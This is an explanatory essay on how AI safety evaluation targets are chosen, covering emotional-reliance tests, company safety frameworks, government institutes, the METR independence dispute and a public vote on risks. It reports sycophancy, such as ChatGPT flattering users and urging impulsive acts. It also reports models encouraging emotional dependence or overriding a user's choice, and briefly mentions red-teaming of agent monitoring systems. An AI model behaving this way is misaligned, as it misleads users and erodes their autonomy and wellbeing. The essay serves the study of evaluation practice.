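# Who Decides What AI Safety Evaluations Measure

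## What an evaluation measures, and the choices behind it

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can cause a particular harm, or tends to. Developers run these tests before they release a model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. Government institutes and a small group of specialist testers also run them. The results help a developer decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Somebody first has to choose which harms to test for, and the results cannot lead a developer to stop a release over a harm that nobody tested for.

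OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a gap. In late April 2025 the company released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic: the chatbot flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The automated test results had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process, so no test score supported the testers' concern. OpenAI launched the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

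### Kinds of evaluation

The most common kind of evaluation is the benchmark, which combines a fixed set of questions or tasks with a metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can run benchmarks cheaply and often while they build a model. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers change tactics as they go, so they can find failures that nobody thought to write a question about, though two teams may find different ones.

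A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. It may be a benchmark or a red-teaming exercise. Testers usually compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires a set response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. This met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, so the company's rules required safeguards even for internal use of the model.

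### Six decisions inside one test

Over-reliance on chatbots is a good example of the choices behind an evaluation because so little about it is fixed in advance. It came first when one survey asked the public to rank AI risks. A developer that wants to know whether its chatbot fosters over-reliance has to choose a target, a definition, a set of test items, a scoring rule, a threshold and a consequence.

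The evaluation target is the harm, capability or behaviour that the testers want to measure. OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 in August 2025 without any test for emotional reliance. It built one that autumn and ran it on the August model, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The model scored 0.507, meaning that about half its responses complied with OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment. An updated model scored 0.976 in October. OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models were handling badly, so the August score makes the model look worse than it was in everyday use. But OpenAI could not have considered that score in August, because the test did not yet exist.

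What evaluations measure also changes over time. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, give the example of "crashworthiness" in cars, which in Europe expanded to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. An evaluation can hardly detect over-reliance on a system unless it takes account of how people interact with it, and the paper cites a count showing that by December 2023 fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI did so.

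The next choice is how to define what is being measured. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports a common definition of overreliance as accepting a wrong output, or handing over a decision when doing so is undesirable. It treats gradual loss of skill and emotional overdependence as separate problems. A chatbot that is always accurate and very affectionate could pass a test based on the common definition but fail one for emotional overdependence.

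The emotional version is also harder to define. A wrong answer gives testers a clear line, but nobody has established how much comfort from a machine is too much. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines overreliance by its character rather than its amount, as reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. It lists 14 behaviours as signs, the most widespread of which was treating the AI as a genuine companion with experiences of its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, does not count calling an AI "friend" as reliance if the person is otherwise functioning well, and records it on a separate scale for attachment. The same chat could therefore show a sign of overreliance under the first scheme and not count as reliance under the second.

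Even with the definition fixed, the same transcripts can yield very different but accurate figures, depending on what researchers count. Nguyen and colleagues studied conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63.2 per cent of conversations but in 9.8 per cent of the users' messages. They could trace harm to the relationship with the AI in 10.5 per cent of conversations.

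The test items are the situations that testers put to the system or its users. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people choose a chatbot's answer even when it is wrong, and whether they check its facts. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), researchers asked young adults to rate statements such as "I rely too much on AI chatbots". OpenAI tests the model without users, on more than 1,000 conversations that it selected for difficulty. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the earlier GPT-5 behaved as desired in half of these. In ordinary traffic, the company saw possible signs of heightened attachment in about 0.03 per cent of messages. The first figure measures how well the model handles hard cases and the second how often such cases may arise, so a reader's impression of the risk depends on which figure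 they see.

The length of a conversation can also change the result. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, had a language model play the user in exchanges of up to six turns with ten models. In one exchange, it played someone who felt unheard by a sister. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its own responses from human understanding, but when the user pressed the comparison, it called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". If the test had stopped a turn or two earlier, it would have shown no problem with the model's responses.

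Someone also has to write the scoring rule, and that choice affects how good a model looks. On ImpactBench's Emotional Dependence criteria, the ten models passed an average of 62.8 per cent of the time when passing required good behaviour, such as encouraging healthy coping. They passed 35.0 per cent of the time when it required avoiding bad behaviour, such as claiming feelings for the user or trying to get the user to chat again. The two sets of criteria cover different behaviours, so the gap does not prove that avoiding bad behaviour is harder than showing good behaviour, but a developer who published only the first figure would look much better. Weighting also affects how models rank. On avoiding harm, which 25 of ImpactBench's 26 component benchmarks test, GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second of the ten models if every conversation counts equally, and fourth if every benchmark does.

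The choice of grader is part of an evaluation's scoring rule. OpenAI's automated graders rated the October model 97 per cent compliant on emotional reliance, compared with 50 per cent for its predecessor. Clinicians who reviewed responses found 42 per cent fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, an older model. The figures do not conflict, because the baselines differ, but the clinicians' result is much less flattering. Across emotional reliance and two related topics, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

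A score shows whether a model passes only if there is a threshold to compare it with. OpenAI's addendum gives none for emotional reliance, and working out the right one is harder than deciding where to publish it. With a threshold of 0.95, the October model passes on emotional reliance but fails the companion test for psychosis, mania and delusion, where it scored 0.926. With a threshold of 0.98, it fails both. The threshold may also vary with the user. For Astra, OpenAI sets stricter limits on emotional reliance for people under 18 than for adults. It also matters whether a limit applies to the number of users affected or to their share, since a fixed share allows more people to be affected as the user base grows. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, which is 150,000 people in every hundred million.

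Finally, a test only provides information unless something happens when a model crosses the line. In spring 2025, OpenAI's "blocking" tests, which could stop a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company tracked hallucination and deception largely to follow progress. After the sycophancy episode, it promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even on imperfect measurements, and in October it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. Instead of blocking a launch, a developer could retrain the model, prompt users to take breaks, or restrict some features for teenagers. Nguyen and colleagues favour graduated responses to recurring patterns over a reaction to any single sign. A model that crosses a threshold can still reach the market, as Astra did after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards.

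### What evidence can settle, and what it cannot

Some disputes about such a test have technical answers, such as whether the automated judge is consistent and whether different people apply the definition in the same way. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran their judge three times on 240 conversations, and it gave the same verdict all three times on 82.5 per cent of them. Nguyen and colleagues found reasonable agreement between people on most of their 14 behaviours. But measurement cannot show whether befriending a chatbot is a harm in itself, or whether over-reliance deserves a place on the list ahead of something else.

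Most of the six decisions mix both sorts of question. OpenAI says that to detect more worrying conversations, it has to accept more false alarms. Statisticians can plot that trade-off, but choosing a point on it means deciding how many harmless users to flag for each troubled one found, which is a judgement about people's interests.

Another ImpactBench conversation shows the same difficulty. A simulated user who couldn't decide between two jobs grew tired of conditional advice and demanded a definite answer. GPT-5.6 Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." The researchers treat this as a failure because the model substituted its own judgement for the user's. One could equally argue that an adult who demands a definite answer should get one. An automated judge could apply either rule consistently.

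Eriksson and colleagues conclude from about 100 critical studies that no benchmark is neutral, and that tests rest on "interwoven technical and normative decisions", a phrase they take from earlier work. These decisions are often hard to see. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half of which relied on a contested definition of what they measured or on no definition. A benchmark without a definition still involves a value judgement, but outsiders have no stated definition to challenge.

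### Degrees of participation

If values shape every part of an evaluation, it is fair to ask why only its makers should supply them. Participation means that people outside the body running an evaluation are involved in designing it, and their involvement can range from very little to a great deal. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four modes of participation by how much the participants get to decide.

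To *consult* people is to collect their preferences or feedback and then decide without them. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians in this sense. They wrote ideal responses, rated the model's answers or gave advice, but OpenAI set the policy and controlled the release. The clinicians contributed as experts on distress rather than as users who might come to depend on the product.

*Including* people means letting them deliberate, usually over options that someone else has framed. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a process that comes close to this. Its illustrative case is a rail operator that wants AI to screen job applicants. Evaluators first interview staff and managers about what worries them. One worry from the interviews is that employees will lean on the tool and lose critical skills. The evaluators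 turn this worry into a defined target, called over-reliance, before anyone picks a metric.

Participants who *collaborate* help create the candidate designs. ImpactBench accepts submissions from outside its team, including the one that led to its Emotional Dependence criteria. Contributors describe the behaviour, the user's situation and the grounds for a pass or fail, and provide supporting evidence. The organisers can still revise, merge or remove submissions. They invite affected communities to take part, although their first call went particularly to known experts, researchers and organisations.

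People *own* an evaluation when they set the procedure as well as the outcome. Delgado and colleagues point to African language-technology researchers and queer AI researchers who formed collectives to design and evaluate systems around their own communities' needs.

Ownership is rare. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research projects that involved outsiders in designing AI systems (evaluation was only part of the work) and found that most only consulted them. Eight of the 80 let participants influence the model, its objectives or its decision thresholds. Three kept community members involved from start to finish. The modes describe who holds power, and Delgado and colleagues do not claim that every project should aim for ownership.

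### Two reasons to involve other people

Delgado and colleagues distinguish two motives for participation. The instrumental motive is that participation leads to better outcomes, and the normative motive is that including the people affected is right in itself. For evaluations, the first becomes an argument from knowledge and the second an argument from legitimacy.

The knowledge argument is that people who live with a system notice harms its testers overlook. Involving them should therefore raise coverage, the share of harms, weighted by importance, that a set of evaluations tests for. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues observe that clinicians, teachers and people with relevant experience can often identify these harms but may lack the skills to build a benchmark, while benchmark builders may have the skills but not recognize the harms. Whether involving these people raises coverage is an empirical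 question. If they only name harms that the evaluations already test for, the argument gives no reason to keep asking them.

That result does not undermine the legitimacy argument, which is that people who bear a risk are entitled to a say in how much of it is too much, whether or not they improve the test. The argument is strongest where expertise cannot settle the question, such as whether a chatbot friendship is harmful. Its weakness is that it is hard to decide who speaks for the people affected. Some users say companion chatbots have eased their loneliness, and even their suicidal thoughts. The parent of a teenager who has withdrawn from other people to talk to one would probably set a different limit, and both the users and the parent have a claim to be heard.

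A project can satisfy one argument and neglect the other. OpenAI's clinicians brought knowledge, but users had no say. A vote among users on the pass mark would give them a say, but might teach the testers nothing about how chatbots fail. Delgado and colleagues warn that when the motive is instrumental, the "better" outcome an organiser has in mind may be profit or its own legitimacy, and it can get either by consulting people without changing any tests.

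## How developers, governments and outside testers choose targets now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each choose their most important evaluation targets in a safety framework, a document that the company writes and can revise itself. These frameworks, which developers began publishing in 2023, list the dangerous capabilities a company will look for, its capability thresholds and what it will do when a model crosses one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for later law in California, New York and the European Union, so a target that one company picked can end up in rules that bind its competitors.

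### What the three frameworks cover

All three frameworks deal with catastrophic harms, though their lists of these harms only partly overlap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, covers harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic handles other harms through its usage rules and its research on social effects. None of the frameworks sets a threshold for emotional reliance on a chatbot, which OpenAI tests for separately.

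| Target | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Yes | Yes, with nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
| AI that automates AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that acts against its operators | Yes | Research topic only | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No, but in a separate document since May 2026 | Yes |

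The cyberattack row has no threshold for Anthropic, which is surprising because the other two companies both set thresholds there. Anthropic also tests its models' hacking skills, but its policy includes no skill level that triggers a set response.

The same heading can also cover different tests. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. The higher one covers models that could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Questions from a university textbook might help show whether a model is near the lower threshold, but they would be almost useless for testing the higher one.

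Outsiders have no vote in these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees whose job is to keep the company to its public mission. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the company's leadership decides. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google's revision builds on work with experts from industry, academia and government, but Google made the decision. In Delgado and colleagues' terms, the experts' role was consultation at most.

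### How the lists have changed

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as one of four "tracked categories", the capabilities that the company measures against set thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a rewrite dated 15 April 2025, tracks three and omits persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the rewrite as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

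The rewrite also set criteria for including a risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion fits these criteria badly because it can work gradually over many conversations, and advertisers and politicians practised it long before chatbots. But OpenAI chose these criteria, and a company that gave more weight to how many people a harm reaches, and less to how suddenly it arrives, could well have kept persuasion as a category.

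Five months later, on 22 September 2025, Google did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it defines as the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result. The two companies make similar chatbots and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they probably made different choices because they disagreed about what a framework is for, not because one knew something the other didn't.

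OpenAI has since returned to harmful manipulation in a different document. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's practices fit California's transparency law and the European code of practice, and it covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI wrote it for regulators, so legal requirements seem to be why manipulation returned. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach. Google widened its own framework again in April 2026, adding "tracked capability levels" in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner.

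Anthropic revises its policy most often, putting five versions into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of its earlier changes gave certain targets a smaller role. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the level it first set did not justify them. Reaching that level would now prompt more testing. In 2025 Anthropic's thresholds still covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but the current ones name only chemical and biological weapons.

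Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the existing threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Readers noticed that the new definition was ambiguous, since "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. In July it revised the definition again. It decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped research up dramatically but something else slowed it down by as much, leaving overall progress level, because the trend might continue.

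That is a defensible account of where the danger lies. But it also excludes one way a model could have crossed the line, and Anthropic, whose models are being tested, made that decision. The April correction shows that outsiders can affect the policy's text, though in this case they commented after Anthropic had adopted it.

The February rewrite also changed Anthropic's commitment to pause development. According to GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic now promises to delay only in particular circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

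### Government institutes and the White House

Government institutes test many of the same models, and ministers decide what the institutes look for. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

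The institute's tests changed less than its new name suggests. Its published pre-release tests had concentrated on weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour from the start. It also kept some work that sounds more like social science than security. In December 2025, its researchers and others published experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain on how well chatbots can shift political opinions. OpenAI had by then stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk.

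The United States went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for security flaws and malign influence in foreign AI systems. That September the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which measured, among other things, how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. None of the three company frameworks contains that target, which the government adopted after a change of administration. Governments answer to voters, so they have a better claim than companies to make such choices. But neither government asked the public about these lists, and few people can have had them in mind when they voted.

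The White House has mostly left companies to decide what to test. Its voluntary AI framework of August 2026 cannot force developers to test for anything. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, quotes a White House official who said that the companies understand what the framework requires, and that the leading ones "need to come to a consensus on what they want". The official added that they were free to throttle their own models if they found the situation so dire. Henry Papadatos, head of the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that he welcomed what companies were doing but that goodwill was not enough of a basis for it.

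Anthropic has signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The developer still usually chooses the evaluator and what to test, except where audit laws such as California's and Illinois's say otherwise.

### Who picks and pays the outside testers

CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as professionals who audit AI systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". Anthropic, for example, publishes Risk Reports that set out how dangerous it thinks its models are. Under its rules for outside reviews of these reports, the company selects reviewers with experience of dangerous-capability evaluations and no financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals involved may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Since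 April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the selection. A full outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers models that have crossed the automated-research threshold and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk.

The tester that appears most often in these arrangements is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR also prototyped the idea of tying safeguards to measured capabilities, which underlies many company frameworks. It relies on donations and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It has never accepted money from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free model use. It also receives government funding, including support from Britain's AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office. METR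 is well funded, and its *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It still depends on the companies for access, which donors cannot provide.

Accenture, a consulting firm, will evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

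Outside testers' access has grown quickly. For a pilot review in 2025, METR worked partly from documents that Anthropic shared, including an unredacted risk report and a draft of an internal critique. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to leave out certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

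That exception turned out to be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

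Companies had more influence over an earlier exercise with four developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that participants had a "silent exit option" and that METR set itself a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. It stands by the conclusions but wants clearer standards for disclosure next time. METR probably had to make some concessions like these to get four competitors to take part.

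Testers who don't depend on developers' money still have their own reasons for choosing targets. METR focuses on loss of control because of its mission. RAND, an American research institute whose AI evaluation centres take no industry money, aims to influence policy. *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (Wei, 2025) advises evaluators to ask whether demonstrating a capability would prompt policymakers to act, even if that means testing something that is "not the most concerning in isolation". This makes sense for an institute that wants its results to be used, but it can also leave a harm untested because policymakers have no ready response to it.

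Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance, not how often a model creates security flaws in the software it writes.

### The dispute over METR

METR's independence became a public issue in September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and named METR as an example. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR was too small and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it granted. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of them. Gyges thought METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards of financial auditing.

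Two days later Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives also considered existing evaluators too close to the top companies. Critics had singled out people at METR for ties to the companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors have funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. One case involved METR's investigation of an incident with OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lead outside investigator was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to join METR.

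METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models. The reply about Christiano addresses the timing of a formal conflict but not Gyges's complaint about the friendships and shared offices that METR itself had disclosed.

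The argument has since spread to the rules that evaluators write for themselves. Apollo Research set out its policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), and METR has its own. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a common standard called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman traces how the same names and donors recur across the forum's members. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 would miss an evaluator's recent job at the company under test, or a pending offer of one. The standard also can do little about an evaluator who softens a verdict in the hope of being invited back. This problem is the hardest to fix with a conflict-of-interest form, because it arises for anyone who needs a company's permission for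 access.

METR's published findings count against the cruder version of the charge, that an outside evaluator wants only to please its host. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

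But these disagreements concerned a risk already on Anthropic's list. Personal ties may influence which risks an evaluator thinks deserve attention more than how honestly it assesses a given risk. People who trained together, share an office and rely on the same donors tend to worry about the same things, so they can be candid with one another and still overlook the same harm.

### Speed, knowledge and access

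There is a serious case for leaving the choice of targets with developers, governments and outside testers, and the first argument is speed. Speed is a better reason for letting specialists revise the details of tests than for letting them choose the categories. Anthropic gave up fixed, board-approved tests in 2024 partly because its most accurate ones kept changing, and a committee that had to agree each new version of a biology test would soon be approving obsolete ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, describes tests of Astra over "the past few days" and a decision the previous night that the company could not rule out critical cyber capability. No public consultation could have been completed in that time, but the category had been in OpenAI's framework since 2023, so consulting people about the list of categories would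 not have delayed the decision.

The argument that experts should choose targets because they know more is strongest for weapons and automated research, where few outsiders could write a useful test or even describe a worrying result. It has limits even there, since METR reports that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. The argument is weaker for manipulation. Two well-staffed companies reached opposite decisions about it within five months, which suggests that technical knowledge had not settled whether it belonged on the list.

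Access is the hardest advantage for outsiders to match. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group. Both exercises, which METR lists in its updates, revealed new vulnerabilities that nobody could have found from a public website. Some targets will only occur to people with this kind of access, though others, such as a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager, are easier to see from outside the company.

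None of the three companies or two governments held a public consultation before changing its list. Insiders have added targets as well as removed them. Google added manipulation, Britain added fraud and child abuse, and Anthropic added automated research in 2024. Additions and removals go through the same closed process. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, people who thought it belonged on the list could object, but OpenAI had no duty to answer them.

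## Asking the public which risks to test

In June 2023, before any of the three companies had published a safety framework, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, held a vote among 1,000 Americans on what mattered most for making AI safe. Divya Siddarth, formerly of Microsoft, and Saffron Huang, formerly of DeepMind, founded CIP to experiment with public control of new technologies. CIP's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, written before the vote, describes its aim of connecting the public to the few organisations that decide how AI develops, on timelines "closer to months than years".

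OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant it would meet some participants and respond to the results, but it did not promise to build any test. CIP took no money from developers and kept editorial control, according to Democracy Technologies, an online magazine.

### How the vote worked

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked about evaluations in particular because developers can build them. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) adds that a company that builds a test for manipulation can still build another for bias. CIP recruited a sample that matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, and told recruits that the results would inform decisions at leading AI companies. Over two weeks, participants read pairs of statements and chose the one they preferred from each. Every statement completed a sentence about AI safety that began "I want to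 make sure".

Participants could also write their own statements for others to vote on, a format called a wiki survey, after Wikipedia. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes All Our Ideas, the website that CIP used. Salganik and Levy created the site because ordinary questionnaires rarely turn up answers that the question writers did not think of. They cite an experiment in which researchers asked people what they value in a job. When the researchers offered five answers, virtually everyone chose one of them, but when they left the question open, nearly 60 per cent gave an answer that was not on the list.

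CIP started the vote with 92 statements of its own, covering kinds of harm, who might suffer them, and who should measure them and how often. Participants added 44 more that passed moderation, for a total of 136.

### From votes to a priority score

All Our Ideas turns the votes into a score between 0 and 100. In the version that Salganik and Levy published, the formula is:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

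The score estimates how often a statement would beat another one picked at random. Suppose a statement about over-reliance has appeared in four pairs and won three of them. Its score is 100 × (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67. A statement that nobody has voted on yet scores 50.

A statement with 133 wins and 66 losses also scores 67, but that score is more reliable because it is based on many more votes. If each statement then loses one more vote, the earlier one falls to 57 and this one only to 66. The website shows pairs with few votes more often so that new statements can catch up, but a statement added late may still finish with fewer votes.

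The formula also doesn't account for how popular the competing statements are. A statement that wins six of eight votes against unpopular rivals scores 70, while one that wins five of eight against popular rivals scores 60, even if most people would prefer the second. With enough random pairs, these differences in rivals average out. But every score still depends on the other statements in the pool, and CIP wrote about two-thirds of the pool.

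Some people also vote far more than others, and each vote counts equally, so a representative sample of people can produce an unrepresentative set of votes. Salganik and Levy built a slower statistical model that estimates each person's preferences separately and corrects for uneven voting and the strength of each statement's opponents. In the two surveys where they compared this model with the simple formula, the scores had a correlation of about 0.95. The simple formula therefore probably gets the broad order right, but it is less reliable for statements close together in the ranking. With 200 votes on each statement, chance would typically move a score by about three points, and only four points separated first place from fifth in CIP's results.

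Moderators also shaped the ranking. CIP set its moderation rules in advance and removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant statements, and statements it could not act on. One example of the last kind was the statement that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. Removing it made sense for an exercise meant to produce a list of tests, but nobody could then vote for it.

### What came top

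The five highest-scoring statements all came from participants. If authorship had made no difference, the chance of that would have been about one in 330. Salganik and Levy found something similar in two surveys. Residents wrote eight of the ten most popular ideas for a greener New York City, and respondents wrote seven of the top ten in a survey on education by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Respondents had contributed most of the ideas in those surveys, and their ideas varied more in popularity than the rest, so some were likely to do very well. CIP's participants wrote only a third of the statements, so the number they wrote cannot explain their success.

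The winning statements may have done well partly because of their wording. OECD staff noticed that the winning ideas in their survey used "the language of principles", and so did several winners here. The statement in fourth place asked that AI be "used to help (not hurt) people", which is hard to vote against and gives a tester nothing to measure. One of CIP's own statements, that a language model should not pretend to be human, is much easier to test but also easier to disagree with.

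The winning statement, with 67, was that people should fully understand what AI models are and how they work. It continued, "Over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern." A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66. The winning statement makes two points, so some of its supporters may have cared mainly about public understanding and others about over-reliance.

CIP then sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked the categories by average score. The categories contain 166 entries in total, so some of the 136 statements seem to belong to more than one category.

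| Rank | Category | What it covers | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | Human control and monitoring | 5 |
| 2 | Understanding | Whether people know how AI works | 5 |
| 3 | Governance | Regulation, accountability, transparency | 32 |
| 4 | Misuse | Scams, hacking, weapons, disinformation | 19 |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | Accuracy and reliability | 12 |
| 6 | Advanced AI | AI "taking over" or developing survival instincts | 10 |
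| 7 | Ecosystem | Monopolies and arms races | 6 |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | Unequal treatment of different groups | 14 |
| 9 | Social and economic | Jobs, inequality, democracy | 21 |
| 10 | Legality | Copyright and compliance with the law | 5 |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | Privacy, toxicity, persuasion, child safety | 18 |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | Critical thinking, literacy, creativity | 3 |
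| 13 | Wellbeing | Mental and social health | 4 |
| 14 | Accessibility | Who can use AI and whom it affects | 9 |
| 15 | Non-interference | Harm from heavy-handed regulation | 3 |

CIP concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. It pointed out that governance came third despite being by far the largest category, with 32 quite varied statements. But the comparison is awkward because regulation is a way of dealing with harms, and someone who prefers it to a statement about scams may expect it to prevent scams too. Participants also did not favor every level of regulation. A statement that AI should be regulated like nuclear weapons had the third-lowest score, 35. A statement in favor of getting rid of regulations and letting AI "run wild" had the lowest, 20.

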